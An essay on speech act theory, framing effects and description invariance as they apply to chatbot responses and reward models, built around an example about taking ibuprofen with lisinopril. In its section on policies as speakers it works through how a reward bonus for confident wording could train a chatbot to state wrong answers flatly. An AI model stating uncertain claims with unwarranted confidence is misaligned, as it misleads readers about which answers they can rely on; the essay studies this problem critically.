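# Model responses as speech acts and when rewording changes their value

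## Content, force and commitment in a chatbot's response

A speech act is something a person does in saying or writing something, such as stating a fact, making a guess, giving advice or refusing a request. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin developed the idea in lectures published after his death as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), and the American philosopher John Searle built it into a systematic theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Both had human speakers in mind, but their distinctions also help in thinking about chatbots, because developers train chatbots on judgements about which of two responses is better. Two responses can give much the same information even though one states it as fact and the other offers it as a guess.

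Take a user who is on lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, and who asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. The chatbot might give any of these five responses:

- Flat answer: "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure."
- Hedged answer: "I'm not sure, but I think ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure."
- Advice: "Don't take ibuprofen while you're on lisinopril."
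- Refusal: "I can't help with questions about combining medicines."
- Redirection: "Please ask a pharmacist whether you can take ibuprofen with lisinopril."

The medical claim is sound. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and according to Upsher-Smith's US prescribing information for its brand of lisinopril, *ZESTRIL (lisinopril) tablets, for oral use* (2025), NSAIDs may reduce the drug's effect on blood pressure. Britain's National Health Service lists ibuprofen by name among the medicines that may not mix well with lisinopril, on its *Lisinopril* page (last reviewed February 2026). The flat answer is incomplete, though. Upsher-Smith also warns that the combination may harm the kidneys of patients who are elderly, short of fluid or already have poor kidney function, sometimes causing acute kidney failure, and that the damage is usually reversible.

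The chatbot starts from a true claim, but its advice is stricter than these sources support. Upsher-Smith tells doctors to monitor the kidneys of patients who take both drugs, so it expects that some patients will. The health-information site Patient.info, in *Can I take Lisinopril and Ibuprofen together?*, recommends against regular use, suggests paracetamol as the generally safer choice, and tells anyone who must take ibuprofen to keep to the lowest dose for the shortest time.

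### What a speaker does with words

Austin separated three things a speaker does at once. The locutionary act is uttering words with a particular meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as informing or warning. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as convincing or alarming somebody. Suppose a pharmacist gives a customer the flat answer. She produces an English sentence about two drugs, asserts that one interferes with the other (and probably warns the customer), and persuades the customer to put the ibuprofen back. The shorter words for the last two are *force* and *effect*.

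The same force can easily have different effects. A nervous customer might hear the same sentence and stop taking the lisinopril instead. The pharmacist has then made the same assertion with the same force, but the effect is dangerous. For Austin, force depends on convention and on the hearer's grasp of what the speaker is doing, which he called uptake. Effects depend on how the hearer then responds, which the speaker controls only loosely.

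In *Speech Acts* (1969) Searle wrote the structure of an illocutionary act as F(p), where p is the propositional content, the state of affairs the utterance is about, and F is the force. "Sam smokes habitually", "Does Sam smoke habitually?" and "Sam, smoke habitually!" have the same p and differ in F. The notation also distinguishes promising not to come, F(not-p), from making no promise to come, not-F(p). This matters for refusals, because declining to state that ibuprofen is safe is a different act from stating that it is unsafe.

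In the mid-1970s Searle sorted forces into five classes.

| Class | What the speaker does | Form of the content | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | Commits to the truth of p | Any claim p | Stating, guessing |
| Directives | Tries to get the hearer to do something | The hearer does A | Ordering, requesting, advising |
| Commissives | Commits to a future action | The speaker does A | Promising, guaranteeing |
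| Expressives | Expresses an attitude to some fact | A fact about the speaker or hearer | Thanking, apologising |
| Declarations | Makes p true by declaring it | Any claim p | Declaring war, resigning |

Searle allowed force to vary in strength within a class. Guessing that p and swearing that p are both assertives, because both present p as true, but they differ greatly in *commitment*, meaning what the speaker becomes answerable for. If p turns out false, someone who swore to it owes an explanation that someone who guessed does not.

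A speech act also has to meet certain conditions. Austin distinguished misfires, where the act is not performed (a passer-by "marries" two strangers in the street), from abuses, where it is performed but flawed (a man promises with no intention of keeping his word). Searle replaced this distinction with four kinds of condition. For an assertion, the content may be any proposition. The speaker must have evidence for it, and it must not be obvious to both parties that the hearer already knows it. The speaker must also believe it. Finally, the utterance must count as an undertaking that the proposition represents an actual state of affairs. Advice has other conditions. Its content must be a future act of the hearer, and the speaker must have some reason to think the act will benefit the hearer. A chatbot with excellent evidence about NSAIDs but no knowledge of the user's age or health is therefore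 in a better position to assert than to advise.

### How far the five responses share their content

Describing the five responses as the same information packaged differently is nearly right for the flat and hedged answers. Both have the content that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, but in the hedged answer "I'm not sure, but I think" lowers the speaker's commitment to it. If a trial showed that ibuprofen had no such effect, both answers would be mistaken about the same thing. However, theories of hedging disagree over whether "I think" belongs to the force or is part of what the speaker claims.

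Other hedging words are harder to classify as force or content. The "may" in the sentence about blood pressure in Upsher-Smith's document could signal the manufacturer's doubt about whether the interaction exists, or it could report that the interaction appears in some patients and not in others. Only the first reading weakens the force. On the second, "may" is part of the content, and the sentence can still be a flat assertion. The "can" in the flat answer reports variation in this way. A developer who deleted every "may" and "can" from a chatbot's medical answers to make them sound more confident would also change some of their content and make some of them false.

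The common-content description fits advice less well. Searle gives directives the content that the hearer does A, so the content of the advice is that the user does not take ibuprofen while on lisinopril. That proposition is about the user's conduct and does not mention blood pressure. The user can only infer the interaction by assuming that there is some reason for the advice, and the reason might instead be the kidneys, stomach bleeding, or a company policy of discouraging all combinations. Inferring a recommendation from the flat answer is just as unreliable, since a user with a bad back and well-controlled blood pressure may accept the whole answer and still sensibly take ibuprofen for two days.

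The refusal and the redirection have the least in common with the other responses. In Searle's scheme a refusal fits best among the commissives, and its content is that the chatbot will not do what the user asked. The redirection is a directive, like the advice, and its content is that the user asks a pharmacist. Neither contains the claim about blood pressure or its denial. A user may still draw a conclusion about the drugs from a refusal, perhaps that the combination must be dangerous. Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on which questions the chatbot refuses. If it refuses every question about combining medicines, it would have refused the same question about paracetamol, so the refusal is no evidence about ibuprofen.

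The comparison between flat and hedged answers changes the force F while keeping the content p nearly constant. In the other pairs, both change, so anyone who finds that people or machines prefer one response must separate at least two possible explanations.

### How a reward model scores a response

These preferences shape a chatbot through a reward model. Developers start with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to generate likely continuations. They then train it to give better responses, and call it the policy during this training. The training requires a score for each response. Few people can reliably say whether a response deserves 6.2 or 6.8, but they find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer. Developers therefore show human raters, or another AI model, a prompt with two responses, record the choice, and repeat this many thousands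 of times. The reward model is a second model that learns from these choices to score any single response.

The link from choices to numbers is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

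P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The larger the gap in A's favour, the closer the probability comes to one.

Suppose the flat answer has a score of 1.4 and the hedged answer 0.6. From this gap of 0.8, the formula predicts that raters choose the flat answer 69 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit raters' recorded choices by reducing a total penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is about 0.37 when a rater picks the flat answer and about 1.17 when a rater picks the hedged answer. If 69 out of 100 raters choose the flat answer, the total penalty is smallest when the gap equals ln(69/31), which is about 0.8.

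Only the gap between the scores has meaning. Scores of 101.4 and 100.6 would give the same prediction, so we can ask whether the flat medical answer should outscore the hedged one, and by how much, but not whether 1.4 is a good score on its own.

A small gap in reward between two responses can greatly change how often the policy gives each one after training. Developers typically train the policy to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, with β setting the size of the penalty. In theory, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two responses by e^(gap/β). If the policy began by giving the flat and hedged answers equally often, and β is 0.2, a gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the flat answer by e^4, or about 55. Raters who split 69 to 31 would then have produced a chatbot that gives the flat answer about 55 times for every hedged one. Real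 training only approximates this optimum, but optimisation generally turns a moderate preference among raters into a strong tendency in the policy.

The recorded choice doesn't show why a rater made it. One rater may prefer the flat answer because she checked the claim and thought the hedge unwarranted. Another may find "I'm not sure" irritating, and a third may like shorter responses. These choices all look the same in the data. The 69 per cent could also come from a group in which every rater wavers, or from one in which 69 per cent of raters always want a flat answer and the rest always want a hedged one. The gap of 0.8 therefore combines content, force and effect on the rater.

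### Whether a chatbot can commit itself to anything

One objection to describing a chatbot's responses in terms of force and commitment is that a chatbot has no reputation or licence to lose. A pharmacist who asserts something risks her reputation and perhaps her licence. If a chatbot cannot commit itself to the truth of a claim, then "I'm not sure, but I think" has no commitment to weaken, and the flat and hedged answers differ only in wording.

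Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots make assertions. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) define the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion as the claim that chatbots are the kind of thing that can assert, and that at least some of what current chatbots produce is assertion. They hold that the thesis deserves to be taken seriously but that the recent objections to it are weighty, so they must find a way to do justice to both sides.

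Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that language models do not make assertions. They set two requirements for an entity that asserts: its outputs must have a descriptive function, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A pretrained language model does not meet the first requirement. Fine-tuning it for correctness, or for keeping to sources, may change that, but the model still does not meet the second, because assertion is a social practice with norms and nobody can hold the model to them. The second requirement bears on hedging, because people hedge partly to limit the blame they will face if they are wrong, and a speaker who cannot be blamed does not have that reason to hedge.

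Justin Tiehen makes a more sweeping argument in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026). He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn causal relations from non-causal statistical data alone. The illustration comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836. The chance of rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. Prayer did not cause the rain, but drought led people to pray, and drought in that region also tends to give way to rain. The correlation alone cannot show which causal explanation is true, and in Pearl's view standard deep learning models have only correlations to learn from. Tiehen adds that understanding beliefs and intentions requires having a causal theory of them, a "theory of mind", and that asserting something means intending to cause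 a belief in somebody through their recognition of that intention. He concludes that a system with no grasp of causes cannot form such an intention, so it can utter "It is raining" but cannot assert it, make a request or promise, or perform any other speech act.

Language models do well on tests of theory of mind, which is awkward for this view. Tiehen cites a study in which GPT-4 answered 93 per cent of questions about sixth-order mental states correctly (what one person knows that another believes that a third wants, and so on), against 82 per cent for human adults. He replies that the models have learned statistical relations among words like "belief" and "intention", which is a different mechanism from a causal theory of minds. The reply is coherent, but the argument still needs two contested premises. The first is Pearl's claim about deep learning, which researchers dispute, as Tiehen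 grants. The claim also may not fully apply to a policy in training with a reward model, because the policy produces responses and receives scores that depend on them, which is closer to acting on the world than to reading about it. The second premise is that speech acts require mental states about other mental states, which Tiehen says he assumes without argument. On a rival account, to assert is to express a belief, and a speaker might do that with no concept of belief. Tiehen suggests that a defender of his view could still leave room for chatbots to make what Williams and Bayne call "proto-assertions", a less demanding relative of assertion.

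Tiehen holds that a chatbot's sentence keeps the conventional meaning of its words. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that on the main theories of meaning the sentence has no literal meaning, because the chatbot has no communicative intentions and does not follow linguistic conventions. But he is more accommodating than Tiehen in insisting that people plainly learn things from chatbots, as when someone asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and is told "Ouagadougou". He explains this by saying that users make believe that the chatbot is a character who speaks. Similarly, a person who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot to convey where Crotone really is. The pretence yields knowledge in the way a map or a measuring instrument does.

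In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) locates the problem on the hearer's side of the exchange. Assertions, promises and orders always generate commitments for the speaker and entitlements for others. When a chatbot produces one, nobody seems to bear the commitment, which he calls a responsibility gap. He denies that treating the chatbot as a proxy for somebody else closes the gap. Responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

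The objection assumes that if chatbots do not assert, their wording makes no difference, and most of these positions do not support that assumption. On Tiehen's view, "I'm not sure" still has its ordinary English meaning, and readers have reason to give less weight to the claims that follow it if such claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones. On Mallory's view, a hedge works like a wide margin of error on an instrument's display. A reader who ignores the margin makes a mistake, even though the display is not a promise. On both views, wording affects what a reader may reasonably rely on. Butlin and Viebahn's work suggests another reply, because they also consider people who use an AI system to make proxy assertions. A company that puts a chatbot on its website can face sanctions even if the chatbot cannot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to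 compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Löhr rejects the proxy account, and if chatbots do not really speak, a hedge changes only how readers react. But the tribunal's decision depends on the customer's reasonable reliance on what he read and the company's responsibility for it, not on whether the airline counts as the speaker in Löhr's sense. When the speaker is a chatbot, *commitment* can therefore mean the reader's reasonable reliance and the company's responsibility, without any claim about the machine's mind. The two do not always change together. A provider may try to limit its liability with a standing notice that the chatbot makes mistakes, but the same notice appears under flat and hedged answers, so only the wording of the response can help a reader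 decide which answers to trust.

### Different standards for different acts

In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) argue that there is unlikely to be a "single evaluative yardstick" for everything a conversational agent produces. They use Searle's five classes of speech act and try to avoid assuming that the systems have minds. An assertive is valid if it corresponds to the facts. A directive, such as a medical app telling a user to seek therapy immediately, has no truth value of that kind, so they judge it by whether it gets the relation between means and ends right and whether the user has reason to want the end. A commissive is valid if the speaker keeps the commitment, which a system with no memory of making it is unlikely to do. They are wary of chatbots that express feelings, and they think chatbots should mostly avoid declarations because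 chatbots lack the authority to make them.

In the ibuprofen example, a rater needs only the prescribing information to check the flat answer. To judge whether the advice is good, the rater also needs to know about the user's kidneys, how much pain she is in and whether she can take paracetamol. For the refusal, the rater has to consider whether the chatbot had good grounds to withhold an answer, and for the redirection, whether the user can reach a pharmacist.

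Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of good conversation promising but too general to fill the gap. Under these maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they have evidence for, keep to the point and be clear. But what counts as enough information or enough evidence varies with the setting. A scientific paper needs more support for its claims than a school textbook does, and two scientists trading hunches need less than either. The hedged answer might be right for two doctors thinking aloud but too timid for a hospital's information page.

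A reward model scores every response on one scale, but this does not conflict with their rejection of a single yardstick, because one scale can cover several criteria. The model could in principle score a claim by its truth and a piece of advice by its fit to the user's needs. Whether it does so depends on what the raters attended to when they chose between responses. If they rewarded only factual accuracy, the advice not to take ibuprofen would be scored on the claim about blood pressure behind it, however badly the advice suited the person who asked.

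## When two wordings count as the same option

A reward model scores every response, so its developers have to decide which changes of wording may change the score. Decision theorists have long had a principle for a similar question, called *description invariance*. It requires that a preference stay the same when only the description of an option changes. A shopper who would pay £4 for a packet of mince labelled "75% lean" should pay £4 for the same packet labelled "25% fat".

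The best-known apparent violation comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes:

- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a one-in-three chance that all 600 people will be saved, and a two-in-three chance that none will.

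Another group, with the same background story, had these two:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a one-in-three chance that nobody will die, and a two-in-three chance that all 600 people will.

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C have the same outcome. B and D are the same gamble, and all four programmes have an expected toll of 400 deaths. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose A, and only 22 per cent of the second group chose C. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Sher and McKenzie write in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that Tversky and Kahneman regarded description invariance as so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from such results that no theory of choice can be both "normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

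### The principle applied to rewards

For a reward model the principle takes this form. Let x be a prompt, and let y and y′ be two responses to it. If y and y′ are equivalent, then

r(x, y) = r(x, y′)

In the idealised case, when two wordings receive equal rewards, training does not change how often the policy chooses one relative to the other.

A very strict definition of "equivalent" makes the principle trivial, and a very loose one forces the reward model to ignore differences that matter to users. The definition also can't treat wordings as equivalent just because they are close in meaning. If "I'm certain" gets the same reward as "I'm almost certain", and that gets the same reward as "I'm fairly sure", a long enough chain gives a statement of certainty the same reward as a wild guess. A developer must either require an exact match or let the reward change slightly with each step.

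Here is how four candidate definitions compare some other responses with the flat answer "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure."

| Response compared with the flat answer | Same sentence? | Same content? | Same speech act? | Same effect on the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lisinopril can lose some of its effect on your blood pressure if you take ibuprofen." | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
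| "I'm not sure, but I think ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure." | No | Yes, if "I think" belongs to the force | No | Depends on how she takes the hedge |
| "Can ibuprofen weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure?" | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| "Don't take ibuprofen while you're on lisinopril." | No | No | No | Yes, if she leaves the ibuprofen alone either way |
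| "Please ask a pharmacist whether you can take ibuprofen with lisinopril." | No | No | No | Yes, if the pharmacist tells her the same thing |

If two wordings count as the same option only when they are the same sentence, requiring equal scores for the same option rules nothing out. Any reward model that always gives the same score to the same input meets that requirement, including one that takes off two points for the word "lose".

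Defining the same option as *same content* stops a reward model from favouring one synonym over another, but it ignores what the speaker does with the content, such as asking or asserting it. On Searle's analysis, a question can have the same content as its answer, so this definition would give a chatbot full reward for rephrasing the user's question as a statement or simply repeating it. If "I think" marks force rather than content, the definition also treats a flat answer and a hedged one as the same option.

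Two wordings count as the *same speech act* when they have the same content, force and degree of commitment. Such a rewording is a force-preserving paraphrase, like the one in the table's first row. This definition ignores style, which sometimes matters. "NSAIDs may attenuate the antihypertensive effect of ACE inhibitors" makes much the same claim as the plain sentence, but about the wider drug classes, and many patients could not follow it. Austin's idea of uptake partly addresses this problem. A speaker has not informed a patient who doesn't understand the sentence, so for that patient the technical and plain wordings are different acts.

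Under a *same effect* test, two wordings are the same option if everything that happens to the reader is the same, regardless of how it happens. "Ibuprofen will stop your heart" might keep the user away from ibuprofen as reliably as the true answer does. If only her behaviour counts, the lie and the truth deserve equal reward. Counting her beliefs as effects too separates those two, but effects still vary from reader to reader, so the same pair of responses would be equivalent for a calm user and different for a nervous one.

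### What a reader learns from the choice of wording

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie proposed a different test in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). They call two wordings *information equivalent* when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice of wording. Two wordings are logically equivalent when each must be true if the other is. The mince labels are logically equivalent, but they may still not be information equivalent.

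Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that two logically equivalent statements, A and B, can give a listener different information. A listener never receives the bare fact A, but learns that a speaker said "A", which is a different fact from a speaker's having said "B". They are replying to the argument that if A and B each follow from the other, anything that follows from one also follows from the other, so knowing A should have the same influence on a decision as knowing B.

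Their formal version is short. Let C be some background condition that matters to the choice, and suppose that speakers are likelier to say "A" when C holds than when it does not:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not-C)

If "A" and "B" are the only wordings available, Bayes' rule gives

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

A rational listener should therefore find C more likely after hearing "A" than after hearing "B", even though the two sentences are true in exactly the same cases.

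To test whether speakers choose wordings in this patterned way, Sher and McKenzie had people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the outcome. Some participants had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had one with five white sides and one black. The dice were secretly weighted, so that some fell mostly on the rarer colour. When the rolls came out three black and three white, 83 per cent of participants said that black had come up three times out of six if black was the rare colour, compared with 36 per cent if it was the common one. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than the die's appearance suggested. Colour on a die carries no emotional charge, so a preference for cheerful or gloomy words cannot explain the pattern.

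That experiment is about speakers. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether listeners' inferences are enough to produce a framing effect, using 414 students and a story about recruiting a high-school basketball player. Students who read that the player "made 40% of his shots" rated his value at 4.93 out of 10 on average, and those who read that he "missed 60%" rated it at 3.42. Other students read one of the two descriptions and estimated how a typical player shoots instead of rating this one. Their average estimate was 42 per cent of shots made if they had read "made" and 49 per cent if they had read "missed". The researchers then gave each estimate to a new student, along with the full description that the player made 40 per cent of his shots and missed 60 per cent. These students all read the same description, yet their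 ratings averaged 5.50 when the estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed".

The inference alone reproduced a gap of about 1.0 point, against 1.5 in the ordinary version. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, but pleasant and unpleasant associations could still explain part of the effect. In a second experiment with 364 people, Leong and colleagues found that the framing effect was smaller among people who knew more about basketball, falling from a predicted 2.27 points for those who got every quiz question wrong to 0.56 for those who got every one right. Knowledge of basketball made almost no difference to the same people's reactions to a medical treatment. This pattern would be expected if people use the wording to fill gaps in what they know, although an unplanned analysis found it only among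 women. The men showed no framing effect in the basketball story at any level of knowledge.

More recent evidence comes from sentences that compare groups. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" says the groups are equal, but by making boys the standard it can suggest that boys are naturally better. In the first experiment of *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 American adults read a report containing sentences of this kind, with either girls or boys as the standard, and then said who was naturally better at math. People who were good at inferring a speaker's views from such sentences, in a separate test about two invented groups, were more likely to name whichever group the report had used as the standard. The evidence is correlational, and readers could draw the inference without accepting it, since the effect was weaker among those who named these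 sentences as their main influence.

Sher and McKenzie admit that they do not know whether the disease problem works the same way. In a preliminary study, they gave people the full facts about both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. Someone who hears "200 people will be saved" therefore has some evidence that the speaker favours that programme. But the participants nearly always described the gamble by mentioning both people being saved and people dying, and Tversky and Kahneman's participants never saw it described that way.

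### When the speaker is a policy

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot if we treat its policy as the speaker. Suppose a policy answers 100 medical questions and gets 70 right. It states 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones flatly, and it hedges the rest.

| | Flat | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

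A reader who knows these rates should believe a flat answer with probability 56/65, or about 0.86, and a hedged one with probability 14/35, or 0.40. The two wordings are far from information equivalent, even if they have the same content. If the reader asks a pharmacist whenever her confidence is below 0.75, she relies on the 65 flat answers, 9 of which are wrong, and checks the 35 hedged ones.

Suppose that training makes every answer flat while the policy's knowledge stays the same. As far as the reader can tell, each answer now has a 0.70 chance of being right. If she knows about the change, she has to check all 100. If she still trusts flat answers as she used to, she relies on all 100, and 30 of them are wrong. The answers are as accurate as before, but she can no longer use their wording to tell which are more likely to be right.

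A moderate preference among raters could cause this. Suppose the reward model gives flat wording, on right and wrong answers alike, the earlier bonus of 0.8, which multiplied its odds by about 55. If the policy began with an 80 per cent chance of using flat wording for each right answer and a 30 per cent chance for each wrong one, those chances rise to 99.5 and 96 per cent. About 71 per cent of flat answers are then right. A hedge is now stronger evidence of a wrong answer than before, since only 21 per cent of hedged answers are right, but the policy hedges just 1.5 per cent of the time.

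If the reward model had scored the two wordings equally, the idealised policy would have kept its original habits, and the reader could still rely on the figures of 0.86 and 0.40. Equal scores are therefore less harmful than a blanket bonus for sounding sure, but they would not train the policy to improve, for instance by hedging more of its 9 flat errors.

The example also shows that the strictest of the four definitions is not strict enough for every purpose. A reader should believe the same sentence about ibuprofen with probability 0.86 if it comes from the original policy, but 0.70 if it comes from the policy that always speaks flatly. A reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it cannot score the two cases differently. A rater who looks at one pair of responses also cannot see how often the policy speaks flatly when it is wrong. Judging how informative a hedge is requires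 many answers from the same policy.

Two wordings can therefore be the same speech act without being informationally equivalent, and vice versa. "He made 40% of his shots" and "He missed 60%" both flatly assert the same statistic, yet readers draw different conclusions from them. Conversely, if a policy added "I'm not sure" to half its answers at random, a reader who knew this would learn nothing from the hedge, although the words would still express less commitment. The clearest candidates for equal reward are paraphrases with the same force, where the policy's choice between them doesn't depend on anything the reader needs to know.

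### How finely to divide the options

A developer whose reward model scores two paraphrases differently can easily defend the scores by saying that no two wordings are exactly the same option. One might have a softer rhythm and the other a shorter verb, and someone might care about the difference. The philosopher John Broome identified a problem with this kind of defence in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) reviews the debate that followed.

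Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Offered a trip to Rome or a quiet time at home, Maurice stays at home, because cities bore him. Offered Rome or mountaineering, he picks Rome, because mountains frighten him. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, which breaks the rule of transitivity that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But Maurice can sensibly explain his choices, because for him "staying at home" covers two options, one cowardly and one not. Once we separate them, the circle disappears, and he ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and cowardly staying at home last.

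But the same move works for everybody, so if options can be split without limit, transitivity rules out no preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Ranking the first above B and the second below C makes the preferences consistent. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If Herb may split his options as he pleases, he is as consistent as Maurice.

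Broome's remedy is to count two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier. Another version lets us split options as finely as we like but requires people to be indifferent between options that no justifier separates. Cowardice can be a justifier because it makes staying at home a worse thing to do, but the mere fact that Volkswagen was the other share on offer cannot be one.

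This gives sensible results when applied to easy cases of rewording. The flat and hedged answers count as different options when one is right 86 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, because a reader has good reason to distinguish them. Swapping "weaken" for "reduce" gives her no such reason, so the reward should stay the same.

Filipović objects that nobody can list the justifiers without first deciding which preferences are rational, which is what the list was supposed to settle. He imagines that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down a mountain holiday. If feeling silly is a justifier, Herb's dislike of certain pairings of shares seems to be one too, but if it isn't, Maurice may fairly ask why he should disregard something that matters to him. Broome's remedy also gives up a view many decision theorists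 hold, that rationality only requires preferences to fit together and no single preference is irrational on its own.

Having to take a view about what users should want from a medical answer is less of a problem for someone designing a reward, because a developer isn't trying to stay neutral about that and needs such a view anyway. The circularity is harder to avoid. Some raters prefer the flat answer because "I'm not sure" irritates them. The developer wanted the test to decide whether their irritation is a reason to reward flat wording or a bias to remove, but she has to settle that before she can apply the test.

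Other philosophers have tried to limit splitting without judging people's reasons. James Dreier proposed asking Maurice about choices he could never face, such as mountaineering against a version of staying at home that isn't cowardly. Dreier counts Maurice's preferences as consistent if his answers fit his ranking. Filipović replies that Herb could have a matching set of imaginary preferences and would pass too. Filipović suggests describing options coarsely, as things a person can choose whatever the alternatives are, and accepting that transitivity is not required in every situation. Maurice would then have three options, and his circular preferences among them would be reasonable.

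A reward model cannot follow that suggestion, because it gives each response a single score, and single scores cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a rater prefers a flat answer to a hedged one because hedging annoys her, and the hedged answer to a refusal because it is at least informative. But she prefers the refusal to the flat answer, because the comparison makes the flat answer look reckless. If she makes all three choices equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the model predicts even odds in comparisons that she decides the same way every time. The model also cannot treat the flat answer as a different option depending on its rival, because a standard reward model scores each response without taking the alternative into account. It can, however, treat different wordings as different options, since any two strings of words may receive different scores.

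### What the person judging the options knows

In *Description invariance* (2023), Fisher refines the principle to allow for people's limited knowledge. For example, a history student admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline but is unimpressed by the legal defences of someone called Tully, not realising that Cicero and Tully were the same man. He rates the same man's oratory differently under each name, but he is ignorant rather than inconsistent.

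Not knowing that two descriptions pick out the same thing does not always justify evaluating them differently, though. A customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. If she would rate its fit higher when the assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" than when he calls it "the yellow one", she is being a snob, because the brand adds nothing to what she learned by putting the dress on. Fisher therefore also requires that the person think the descriptions might pick out different things, and that the differences be of a kind that would justify different evaluations.

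Fisher then adds two refinements. The first concerns how people interpret descriptions in context. Some readers may take "made 40% of his shots" to mean at least 40 per cent and "missed 60%" to mean at least 60 per cent, and on those readings the player who "made 40%" could really be better. Fisher treats this as a possibility to be tested, and she notes evidence that it cannot fully explain framing effects. The second refinement accommodates Sher and McKenzie's findings. People may evaluate one thing differently under two descriptions if, for all they know, its surroundings differ in a way that matters, such as how well other players shoot. This leaves open whether hints about those surroundings are part of what a sentence means. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) uses the same kind of sentence pair to examine where a sentence's meaning ends and the listener's inferences begin, which matters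 to anyone who defines equivalence as sameness of content.

Fisher also doubts Tversky and Kahneman's proposed test, under which two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem. Studies have found that people usually give consistent answers once they see both descriptions. But comparing two descriptions is a different task from evaluating something under one of them, and Fisher argues that people may reasonably interpret the same words differently in the two settings. Her point applies to reward models because raters usually see two responses side by side, while a user normally sees one. If a rater compares the flat and hedged answers and decides that they are equivalent, that does not show that a user who sees only one would, or should, treat it as they would the other.

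The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further than Fisher. In *Frame It Again* (2020) and a 2022 article, he argues that people can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even when they know that both describe the same outcome. His central case is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his men, and failing his men to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks each description draws attention to real reasons that the other makes less prominent.

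Bermúdez's critics disagree about whether he goes too far or not far enough. Mandel (2022) finds his case unconvincing and objects that he barely examines whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent. If they are not, the experiments support no conclusion about framing or rationality. Fisher thinks that stating description invariance carefully removes much of the motive for relaxing it, because it is far from clear that people regularly violate the principle. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues, by contrast, that framing effects may be rational even in many of the classic experiments. *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, by Sher and McKenzie, connects the dispute to the assumption that a rational person has already ranked every pair of options. Someone who has not yet weighed a daughter against a fleet has no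 settled preference that a new description could contradict.

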